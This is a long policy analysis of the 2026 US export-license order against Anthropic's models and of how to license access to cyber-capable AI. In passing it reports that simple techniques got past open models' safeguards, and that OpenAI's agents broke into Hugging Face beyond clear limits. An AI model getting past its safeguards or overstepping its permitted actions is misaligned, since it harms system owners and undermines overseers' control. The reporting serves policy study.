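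Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required Anthropic to get a license to export either model to any country or to release it to "any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers.

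The order did not restrict Americans. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the finding minor and said several less capable models could produce the same results. After two weeks of negotiations, Lutnick loosened the restrictions in two further letters.

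| Letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | License needed for any foreign person | License needed for any foreign person |
| June 26 | No license needed for listed organizations and their foreign employees, or for Anthropic's foreign employees | No change |
| June 30 | No license needed | No license needed |

The June 26 letter allowed Mythos 5 to return before Fable 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but it also had a short list of known users, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. The letter also exempted foreign employees of the listed organizations, so a user's nationality no longer mattered there. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

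In return for the full withdrawal of the order on June 30, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. It also trained an additional filter for Fable 5, which it expected to block harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 became available again on July 1. Access to Mythos 5 returned more gradually, and Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over which other Glasswing partners could use it.

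Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. In 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel objected to much the same faults in the encryption rules.

### The two powers Lutnick cited

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a license. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. They take effect much faster than an ordinary rule, but nobody outside the government can comment on them first. Security researchers had that chance with the 2015 draft rule on intrusion software, and used it.

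The letter relied on two legal powers. The first comes from section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power.

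Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities were public evidence of the military-intelligence risk. But it found no precedent for using that risk to require a license for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

The emerging-technology power has its own interagency and public notice process, set out in the statute. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed it. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked whether other models had the same capability and what it would take to lift the restriction.

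### Is answering a prompt an export?

An export license requirement applies only if the company is exporting something. Like the arms rules, the Commerce rules cover deemed exports, but the Commerce rules consider only a foreign person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The legal dispute is mainly about whether letting someone use a model counts as releasing it.

Harvard Law Review argues that it probably does not. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology alone does not reveal it. According to Mayer Brown, three BIS advisory opinions on cloud software, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use as outside the export rules if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies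 rely on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

Some members of Congress also seem to have thought that BIS lacked this power. The Remote Access Security Act would let it regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled items. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter. The bill is decent evidence against the department's reading, but it is not conclusive, because legislatures sometimes pass laws just to remove doubt.

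The department's best reply may be that a foreign laboratory could copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. It could do this by distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with working backward from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, to the source code. A skilled engineer can sometimes do that, yet the deemed export rule does not cover object code. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should make access to a model a deemed export when it does not make object code one.

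Distillation is also a slightly odd basis for the order, since an attacker who wants an exploit needs only one working answer, not a copy of the model. Rozenshtein therefore treats the weights, the answers and access to the running model as three separate things the government might control.

Export law applies most easily to model weights. But Fable 5's weights never left Anthropic's servers, so export controls on them would affect few people other than the company's foreign employees.

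An answer might count as technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use something the rules already control. This theory avoids the argument about release, because the user clearly receives the answer. But the result is awkward, because the 2022 rule on intrusion software controls know-how for developing an exploit but not the exploit itself. The government would also have to identify the answers that concerned it, and Lutnick named only the models in his letter.

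The order depended on controlling access, which has the weakest legal support of the three. Rozenshtein still calls the overall legal framework plausible on its face, and he thinks a ban on all foreign access might be defensible as a precaution if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. The case would then depend on technical facts that the two sides disputed.

### The government's defense

The government was concerned about diversion. In his letter, Lutnick described a risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. He said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had imposed export controls only after the company refused.

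Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model. He also said that an "is informed" letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. Commerce could therefore require licenses worldwide with less formal review by other departments than an application for one of those licenses would have received.

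There is a reasonable case for acting quickly, since the rule on intrusion software took more than eight years and a dangerous model could do a great deal of harm within days. But the need for speed does not explain why the government left the restriction in place for 18 days without publishing its evidence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked officials to lift it. Kessler said that assessing models is the job of another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June changes and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the case for an emergency order looks weak, though officials may have had classified evidence about who was trying to use the model.

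Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the withdrawal but wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported.

### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Legion LegalTech, a litigation software startup with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23 it sued the government in federal court in Washington. Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond what the export statute allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which a separate sanctions law protects from some government controls.

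The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers explain in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge decided whether using a hosted model is an export. BIS can therefore make the same claim again, and a company that receives such a letter would have to comply before contesting it. An 18-day restriction can seriously damage a business and still end before a court rules on the merits.

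### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

The government dealt with OpenAI less formally. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

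On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI gave the model to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each company, whereas OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. OpenAI had expected a staggered launch but had not expected the government to approve individual customers. It complied but objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users", including cyber defenders, and should not become the default.

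The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, after a short preview, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning advocacy group. Whether the title is accurate depends on what counts as a license. Anthropic clearly needed a license starting June 12, but no published order barred OpenAI from selling GPT-5.6 to anyone, so OpenAI's customers were not licensed in the strict sense.

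The practical difference was small, however, because a company that declined a request would be taking a considerable risk. OpenAI had just watched the government force a competitor's models offline. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company cooperate, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

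### A framework that nobody outside can read

In July CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported that the White House had begun deciding which organizations could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* summarizes the report, which said that the government now had to approve the access lists for Glasswing and for OpenAI's Daybreak program. Approval went through a government program called Gold Eagle. The White House said participation was voluntary.

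The framework that the executive order had called for was ready at the start of August. Representatives of more than a dozen companies reviewed it at the White House on August 4, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials had no plans to publish it. A Chinese business news article, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), reports that the framework covers only closed models and that the government would not test models with released weights for the time being. The framework therefore leaves out the models whose users are hardest to vet. No single official was in charge of it, and those at the meeting were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details.

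Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a four-point pact with the White House on independent audits and internal controls, Duball reported on September 30 in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The pact continued the government's reliance on self-regulation. The framework itself was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions about it, such as which models it covers and whether companies may share those models with foreign governments.

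By early December Anthropic was reviewing applications for Specialized Access, its highest tier, with the US government. Its two-day target for Defense Access, a lower tier, would leave officials little time to examine each applicant. If the July report was right that government approval covered complete lists of users, it has probably since narrowed to those with the most dangerous permissions.

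### When a company does not know its users' nationality

Nationality works tolerably well as a test in arms export controls because the exporter usually knows who is receiving the item. A manufacturer can check an engineer's immigration papers before showing her a drawing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company had no such papers for them, so a rule that restricted foreigners also cut off Americans.

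AI companies could start collecting information on users' citizenship or immigration status, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for this. Collecting it would be intrusive, because the company would have to ask every user, including citizens, for proof. A passport check would wrongly exclude green card holders, and an ordinary driver's license is poor proof of citizenship.

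Even perfect nationality checks would do little about the danger that Lutnick described, because an intelligence agency can rent an American's account, much as methamphetamine producers paid other people to buy cold medicine. The checks would also exclude a security engineer at a German hospital and many of Anthropic's own researchers. Rozenshtein warns that those researchers may include some of the people needed to fix the safeguards. Nationality may be useful evidence when a company vets a small number of applicants for a powerful model, but it does not work as a rule for who may use a product that people sign up for online.

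### Choosing trusted partners without published criteria

The government has not published criteria for becoming a trusted partner, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI did not name its 20 approved customers. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained of "appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out", O'Brien reported. The Center for American Progress imagines the government secretly giving one political party early access to a model before an election and refusing the other.

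That example is hypothetical. The center does not identify a partner that officials chose for political reasons, and it allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But there was already reason for suspicion, because earlier in 2026 the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then publicly celebrated the June 12 order. The restrictions on OpenAI two weeks later are some evidence that Anthropic was not simply being punished. But without criteria, an official who chose partners fairly has no good way to prove it, and a rejected hospital or software company cannot tell what it would need to change.

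Officials have a reason to keep the test for covered models secret, since developers could train models to evade it. Publishing the criteria for users does not create the same problem. A power company that learns it must run critical systems, check its staff and keep records can qualify only by doing those things, which is what the government wants. The select agent program's grounds for refusal, for example, are set out in statute.

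The Federation proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria based on what an organization does. It also wants outside research centers to assess the test for covered models, because the NSA's director currently helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it. Publishing the criteria would be cheap and could start before Congress passes any legislation. It would give rejected applicants something specific to dispute, though not a right of appeal.

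## Licensing institutions or licensing individuals

A license for a cyber-capable model could belong to a security tester, to the company that employs her, or to both. The US government already uses all three arrangements. A doctor holds a DEA number personally, an arms exporter registers as a company and is responsible for its staff, and a select-agent laboratory needs approval for itself and for each worker.

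| Design | Whom the government checks | Who can lose permission | After a change of job | Protection for someone who reports wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual (doctor) | The doctor | The doctor | The doctor keeps the registration, but needs approval to work in a new state | The employer cannot take the registration away |
| Institutional (arms exporter) | The company, its senior officers and its owners | The company | Permission stays with the company | One official may refuse to sign an application |
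| Combined (select-agent laboratory) | The laboratory, its Responsible Official and each worker | The laboratory, the worker or both | The new laboratory must add the worker | Anonymous hotlines |

### A credential that belongs to a person

Anyone who has a doctor's credential can prescribe in the doctor's name, so the rules are designed to prevent lending and theft. A doctor who prescribes controlled drugs electronically must sign with two of the following: a password, a biometric such as a fingerprint, and a separate device. eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions* forbids doctors to share the password or let anyone else use the device. They must report a lost or stolen device within one business day of discovering the loss, or they may be held responsible for what someone else prescribes with it.

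A personal credential can also make its holder responsible for a whole business. A vet who uses her own registration to stock a practice with drugs is fully responsible for those drugs, as dvm360's *Protecting your DEA registration during practice transitions* warns. Her risk grows when she sells the practice or changes jobs.

Individual credentials can be hard to use across state lines. The DEA tells traveling doctors that they need a registration in every state where they handle controlled drugs. They can transfer a registration between states, but the agency investigates the transfer as if it were a new application.

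Doctors who work only in hospitals or clinics can also prescribe under the hospital's registration. Under eCFR's *Exemption of agents and employees; affiliated practitioners*, the hospital confirms that the doctor may prescribe in that state and adds a personal code to the end of its own DEA number, so each prescription identifies the doctor who wrote it. The hospital keeps a list of the codes, which pharmacies and police can check.

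A doctor who reports an employer for diverting drugs may lose the job but keeps the registration. Workers without a registration are in a weaker position. The DEA expects employees of drug manufacturers and distributors to report a colleague's diversion to the company's security official, and under the eCFR, the company must keep the informant's name confidential. This procedure helps much less when the company itself is diverting drugs.

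### A credential that belongs to a company

The State Department registers an arms exporter and lets the company decide which engineers handle which drawings. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Empowered official* requires the person who signs license applications to be an employee whom the company has authorized in writing, so anyone who leaves the job loses the power to sign. The official is protected against retaliation only for refusing to sign. An engineer who complains to the State Department has to rely on other laws to protect her job, and if she loses it, she has no export permission of her own to fall back on.

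An institution can carry insurance, submit to an audit and pay a large penalty, as RTX did. It can also revoke a dismissed employee's access the same afternoon, which is valuable if the employee is angry and the model can write exploits, though it can do the same to someone who has reported the institution.

### Two approvals

The combined design lets the government bar one worker while the laboratory keeps operating, or suspend the laboratory without declaring all its workers unfit. A worker can visit another registered laboratory for a fixed period if her Responsible Official arranges it. If her access ends, the official must immediately tell the host laboratory, according to the eCFR. A person can also register alone, in which case that person is the Responsible Official.

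The Responsible Official must also give staff the numbers of two government hotlines that take anonymous reports, though in a small team a supervisor may guess who called. A worker can appeal if the government revokes her approval, but this right does not cover a laboratory's decision to end her access. The laboratory must tell the government why it did so, which at least gives officials a chance to notice retaliation.

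### Who finds software flaws

Many people with security skills work outside the institutions that could hold a license. Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 people who use its bug-bounty platform, where companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Two-thirds hunted for flaws part time, and 92 percent were 34 or younger. The three most common countries were India, Bangladesh and Egypt, with the United States fourth.

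The survey shows whom a rule limited to institutions would affect, although it covers only Bugcrowd users and so cannot show what share of all flaws independents find. Many respondents have a suitable employer, since 81 percent of the part-timers work in a security-related field. But an employer has little reason to let its license cover an engineer's weekend work on another company's software, especially if it would be responsible for the engineer's mistakes. Because 82 percent of respondents already use AI in their work, losing access to the better models would put them at a disadvantage.

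Past discoveries could serve as a credential for independents, but many public records don't name the finder. Anthropic already accepts recent public credit as evidence from testing firms. CVE, the main public catalog of software flaws, has a field for the finder's name. Syed (2026), in *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records*, checked all 4,889 records published in a two-week period and found that only 47 percent credited anyone. GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, credited nobody in its 570 records, nor did Microsoft in its 438 or the Linux project in its 416.

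GitHub collects the names and displays them on its web pages, but leaves them out of the records it sends to the CVE catalog. An AI company that automatically checked applicants against the catalog would therefore miss many people with a genuine track record, though an employee who looked at GitHub's pages would find some of them.

A record of good work is also imperfect evidence of honesty. In 2024 an engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool used on many Linux systems. The contributor who planted it, using the name Jia Tan, had done useful work on the project for more than two years and had become one of its maintainers.

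### Professional credentials

CREST, a nonprofit that began in Britain, accredits security-testing companies and separately examines individual testers. Companies must show that their procedures and data handling meet CREST's standards. Testers who pass an exam receive a certificate that they keep when they change jobs. In 2020, crib sheets for some of the exams appeared online. The UK Cyber Security Council awards individuals titles from Associate to Chartered and requires them to follow a code of ethics. The titles are voluntary, so someone who loses one can still work in the field.

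Britain's CHECK scheme comes closest to the select-agent design. It authorizes companies to test government systems and requires the people leading the tests to hold their own qualifications. This works because the government is the customer and can insist on it, but most bug hunters have no such customer. Only 31 percent of Bugcrowd's respondents said they paid for certifications to keep their skills up, so requiring one would exclude many capable people or make them pay for an exam they had managed without.

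American states have tried regulating computer forensics with a license from a neighboring profession, with poor results. In 2007 Texas extended its licensing requirement for private investigators to cover analyzing computer data that is not public, and Michigan passed a similar law the next year. Forensic analysts, who recover evidence from computers, had to consider whether they needed a license designed mainly for people who follow suspects and interview witnesses. In 2008 the American Bar Association urged states not to require a private investigator's license for digital forensics or for testing networks for flaws. The license involved a background check, but experience as an investigator is weak evidence that someone can competently examine a hard drive or test a network.

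### Vouching for biologists

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that institutions vouch for the users of AI tools that design proteins and genomes. A researcher would apply through her university, hospital or company, which would confirm who she is and why she needs the tool. The company hosting the tool would keep a list of institutions it trusts, and could demand more of them for riskier tools.

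The host would also screen the tool's output for resemblance to known pathogens and watch for use that does not fit the researcher's stated purpose. A vaccine developer could reasonably generate sequences that resemble influenza proteins, but the host would investigate if someone who claimed to be studying mitochondria did so. An institution that repeatedly vouched for bad users could lose access for all its users. Hosts would also share lists of those they had removed, whereas AI companies' cyber programs have no such shared list.

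The proposal depends partly on the claim that software cannot reliably tell whether a new protein is dangerous, so the host has to judge the user instead. Cybersecurity has a similar problem, since a host cannot tell from an exploit whether the target system's owner consented.

The other claim is that biological designs have little practical effect until someone makes them in a laboratory, so almost every legitimate user already belongs to an institution or works with one. This doesn't hold in cybersecurity, where a student with a laptop can find a serious flaw and prove it. Feldman and colleagues contrast their specialized tools with general-purpose language models, which many kinds of people have good reason to use. They also concede that a hostile government could set up a front institution and that a dishonest insider could misuse the tool slowly enough to escape notice.

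*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), is more open to users without an institution. It sorts tools into four risk levels and, at the upper three, sets a lower standard for using a hosted tool than for downloading it. The last column here adapts its standards to security.

| NTI's standard for the user | Examples of evidence | Where it applies | Possible equivalent in security |
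|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable and legitimate | Working email address, affiliation or membership in a relevant group | Hosted tools at level 3, downloads at level 2 | Established account on a bounty platform |
| Also has a reason to use the tool | Identity document or video call, publications or conference talks | Hosted tools at level 4, downloads at level 3 | Credited flaws, a professional certificate |
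| Also has a specific project | Grant documents, a colleague who knows the plans | Downloads at level 4 | Written consent from the system's owner |

An applicant without publications or a well-known employer can offer a reasonable explanation instead. This is probably the most useful part of the framework for independent applicants, but somebody has to judge the explanation. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy tend to favor people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One of their interviewees wanted a human to make the decision for that reason. Another noted that some scientists may not want to identify themselves, because their research could make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation. Security researchers in countries that prosecute them for reporting flaws have a similar reason not to identify themselves.

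### Sponsors for independents

Both biology proposals allow an institution or community to vouch for outsiders, and this could work well in security. Suppose a student in Dhaka has reported 30 flaws through a bounty platform. The platform has paid her, so it probably knows who she is. It also knows how many of her reports the companies confirmed and whether she followed their rules. Each company on the platform publishes a list of the systems people may test, which provides the owner's consent. An AI company would struggle to collect all this about a stranger.

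The student would need her own account and security key, since a shared login would hide who did what. She could work under the platform's license with a personal code, as a doctor can under a hospital's. If she attacked a system outside the published list, the AI company could suspend her code without cutting off the platform's other members.

For open-source maintainers, a software foundation could fill the same role. Some foundations already keep good records. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which supports a programming language, gave full credit in all 18 of its CVE records that Syed examined. A maintainer who wants to test her own project is also an easy case, because anyone can see that she controls the code and she can consent to the test herself.

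It is difficult to make sponsors careful without making them timid. Under *Know Your Scientist*, misuse by an outsider damages the sponsor's standing, and a refusal to sponsor someone counts as a sign of risk. Counting refusals this way seems too harsh on applicants, because a sponsor who accepts an unknown student takes a risk and gains little, and so may refuse honest people. If AI companies also punished sponsors for the number of incidents, a platform with thousands of members would do best to sponsor very few of them. It would be fairer to judge a sponsor by its rate of incidents and how quickly it reports them.

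Sponsors would also gain power over the people they vouch for. A bug hunter who publicly accused her platform of burying a report could lose her income and her access to the model at once. An AI company could limit this power by accepting several sponsors per person and by requiring sponsors to give a reason when they withdraw, as select-agent laboratories must. The bug hunter could keep her access for a month while she looked for another sponsor, unless the reason was misuse.

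OpenAI and Anthropic currently reserve exploit development mostly for organizations. Sponsorship would let them give access to more individuals while still having an institution that can carry insurance and accept an audit. For defensive work with less potential for harm, an individual credential with a security key is probably enough without a sponsor.

### An AI agent using a person's credential

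All of these designs assume that a person is at the keyboard, but a tester can now give an AI agent her credential and a target and leave it to work overnight. The prescription rules forbid doctors from letting any "other person" use their device, and an AI agent is probably not a person in that sense. A license for AI models would therefore have to cover agents explicitly.

The rules for doctors' human assistants are a reasonable starting point for AI agents. An assistant can type a prescription, but the doctor must review and sign it and is responsible for any mistakes. The software shows the doctor the drug, dose and patient before the signature, and any later change to them requires a new review. A security tester cannot review thousands of commands this way, but she could sign a statement listing the systems the agent may test, the dates, and the actions for which it must ask her again,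 such as changing data on a live server.

If a licensed tester gives an agent a target whose owner has not consented, she should answer for the attack as if she had carried it out by hand. Her employer or sponsor should answer too if it failed to check the consent. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent violates a clear limit, as OpenAI's own agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Taking away the tester's license would then do little good, because the next customer's agent could do the same. The provider trained the model and can change it, so it should bear most of the responsibility, shared with any other company that wrote the software running the agent.

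A dishonest tester could exploit this by blaming the agent for an attack she wanted. Her instructions would usually show whether she was responsible, if someone kept them. Customers whose requests the provider does not store should therefore have to keep their own tamper-proof logs or accept responsibility for whatever their agents do.

Agents should also have their own credentials, linked to the tester's, so that the provider can tell whether the agent or the tester acted and can stop the agent without locking out the person investigating it. A doctor has one business day to report a stolen device, but an agent with a stolen credential could attack hundreds of systems in that time. An agent's credential should therefore work only on the systems in the signed statement and expire when the test ends.

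## Hosted models, released weights and what a license can hold

A provider can make an agent's credential expire at the end of a test because the model runs on the provider's own servers. Suppliers of older licensed goods lose this kind of control on delivery. A distributor can't take morphine back from a hospital, and the same is true of a bacterial culture sent to another laboratory or rifles sold to a foreign army. After the transfer, the government relies on records, occasional inspections and the recipient's fear of punishment.

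A hosted model stays with its provider, who can log, meter or refuse each request, or cut the customer off halfway through a job. None of the regimes for drugs, pathogens or arms provided for custody this strong.

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its coding tool, Claude Code, by what it concluded was a Chinese state-sponsored group posing as a security company doing defensive tests. Over about ten days, Anthropic traced the accounts, closed them and warned the victims. Because it hosted the model, it could follow the misuse more closely and end it faster than a pharmacist or an arms exporter could have. But the group had still targeted roughly 30 organizations and broken into a few of them.

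### Structured access

An AI model is both a file and a tool, so a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file, much as a keycard opens certain rooms of a building. Shevlane (2022) started from this distinction in *Structured Access*, which gave the approach its name when OpenAI's GPT-3 was the main example.

The alternative was to publish some information about a model and hold back the rest, but Shevlane thought this could not separate good uses from bad ones. Microsoft researchers had tried it with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes gave offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Only people who found a substitute for that code online could use the chatbot, and they could use all of it. The researchers also could not take back what they had published.

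Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. To prevent medical diagnosis, for example, a developer could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who plan to diagnose patients. The second set has to stop users from changing or copying the model, because someone with their own copy can strip out the use controls.

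Some of this is possible on a user's own computer. A developer can encrypt the weights or issue a key that expires. Shevlane called this an uphill struggle, since the developer cannot watch what the user does and the user has plenty of time to attack the protections.

The vetted access programs of 2026 use most of the methods he listed for hosted models, including user tiers, monitoring and revocation. They have not adopted his suggestion of a central host for many developers' models, where experts would apply one set of access standards. Such a host could also have kept the common register of users that the programs lack.

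Shevlane acknowledged the objection that structured access gives developers a lot of power. He answered that publishing a model lets everyone use it but gives them no say over how others use it, and that governments rather than developers could set the rules for access. That answer looks weaker after June 2026, when the government took over some of these decisions without publishing any criteria.

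### What leaves the server

A provider that hosts a model can't control what the model produces once a user has it. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to develop ransomware and sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200 a package. Anthropic closed the account, but this didn't affect the copies already sold. The closest equivalent in drug licensing is a patient who resells pills from a pharmacy. An exploit is worse in one respect, because its owner can sell the same one repeatedly.

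Account credentials can also leak, much as thieves can steal a doctor's DEA number to forge prescriptions. In July 2025 the news site Krebs on Security reported that a US government employee had accidentally published a key to more than 40 xAI models. He took the file down after a warning, but the key still worked. A provider can cancel a key in seconds, which is much easier than recovering a stolen prescription pad, but someone has to notice the leak and act.

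Customers may resell their access, or thieves may steal and resell it. In early 2025, Microsoft described a group that collected Microsoft customers' exposed keys, used them to get into the company's hosted AI service, and sold access to others with instructions for making prohibited images. As in smurfing for cold medicine, the seller sees an apparently lawful customer, not the real user. Microsoft had an advantage over the pharmacies because it could disable the keys and, with a court order, seize a website the group used.

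A rival can also copy some of a model's ability through distillation, by training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review noted that Anthropic has often accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of this. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a quota on each account, one of Shevlane's suggested defenses, would have had to be very low to stop them. The closest older case is the advice that American satellite engineers gave after the 1996 Chinese rocket crash, because there too the recipient could learn something without receiving a drawing or part.

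If someone stole the weights, the provider would lose control over who uses the model. The closest parallel in the older licensing regimes is a laboratory worker who takes a trace of a culture and grows more at home. In the closest AI case, a federal jury in January 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's supercomputers for running AI models, for the benefit of China. Google had vetted him and given him access to the files, so screening customers would not have prevented the theft.

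Stolen weights and distillation are the most serious of these leaks for a licensing regime. A provider can respond to the others by closing accounts, but a thief with the weights or a rival with a distilled model can run it without an account and give it to everyone else.

### Weights that anyone can download

Released weights leave no holder to license. A user who never needed permission can't lose it.

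The built-in refusals are not reliable either. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), working for Anthropic, tested an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the UK's AI Security Institute had a similar experience with other open models. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but usually complied when asked again.

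Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because American models' safeguards had blocked the work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Organizations can also run an open model on their own machines without sending a list of their unpatched flaws to anyone.

Some duties could still apply, starting with the publisher's. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted partners evaluated the model (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A law could require a delay like these, and require the publisher to test the model and warn software makers before releasing the weights. However, an American law would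 most easily reach American publishers, and the best American open model is about three months behind the best Chinese one. The United States would also have to decide whether to keep exempting published software from export licenses.

Companies that host open models could also check users' identities and watch for attacks. Many people rent access from these hosts because the largest open models need expensive hardware. The hosts do not seem to be doing much of this checking now. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 attack a popular browser and met no refusal from any host, including Z.ai itself. They had described the work as a security exercise, but their actions otherwise looked like a real attack.

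A law could also require businesses that deploy open models to keep logs and get the owner's consent before testing a system. Companies with a business to protect would have reason to follow these rules, but a ransomware gang running a model on its own hardware would ignore them.

### How far behind open models are

A license for a closed model keeps an ability scarce only until an open model has it too. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the scores of leading open models on a general index and found when a publicly available closed model had first matched each one. On December 3 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, and the usual figure of about three months comes from this gap. But Kimi's weights had already been public for 29 days, so its lag at release was 64 days. Other major open models in his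 comparison were 71 to 175 days behind at release.

The gap appears to be longer in cybersecurity. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, reported that GLM-5.3, then the top open model, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure came from 70 short tasks and the seven-month figure from simulated attacks on whole networks, which are closer to a real break-in but lack active defenders.

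The estimated lag of open models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and put the lag at four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. One plausible reason is that developers can train for questions they have seen.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks. Anthropic had reserved Mythos 5 for Glasswing members in June. Less than five months later, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

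### How many months a license buys

Suppose open models trail closed ones by *g* months, and a licensing scheme takes *d* months to apply to a new closed model. If the model is on general sale in the meantime, people without a license can use it for the first *d* months. The license requirement then shuts them out until an open model catches up, so it restricts them for at most *g* − *d* months.

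| Lag of open models (*g*) | Scheme takes 1 month (*d* = 1) | Scheme takes 5 months (*d* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months, about the cybersecurity lag | 5 months | 1 month |
| 3 months, about the overall lag | 2 months | None |

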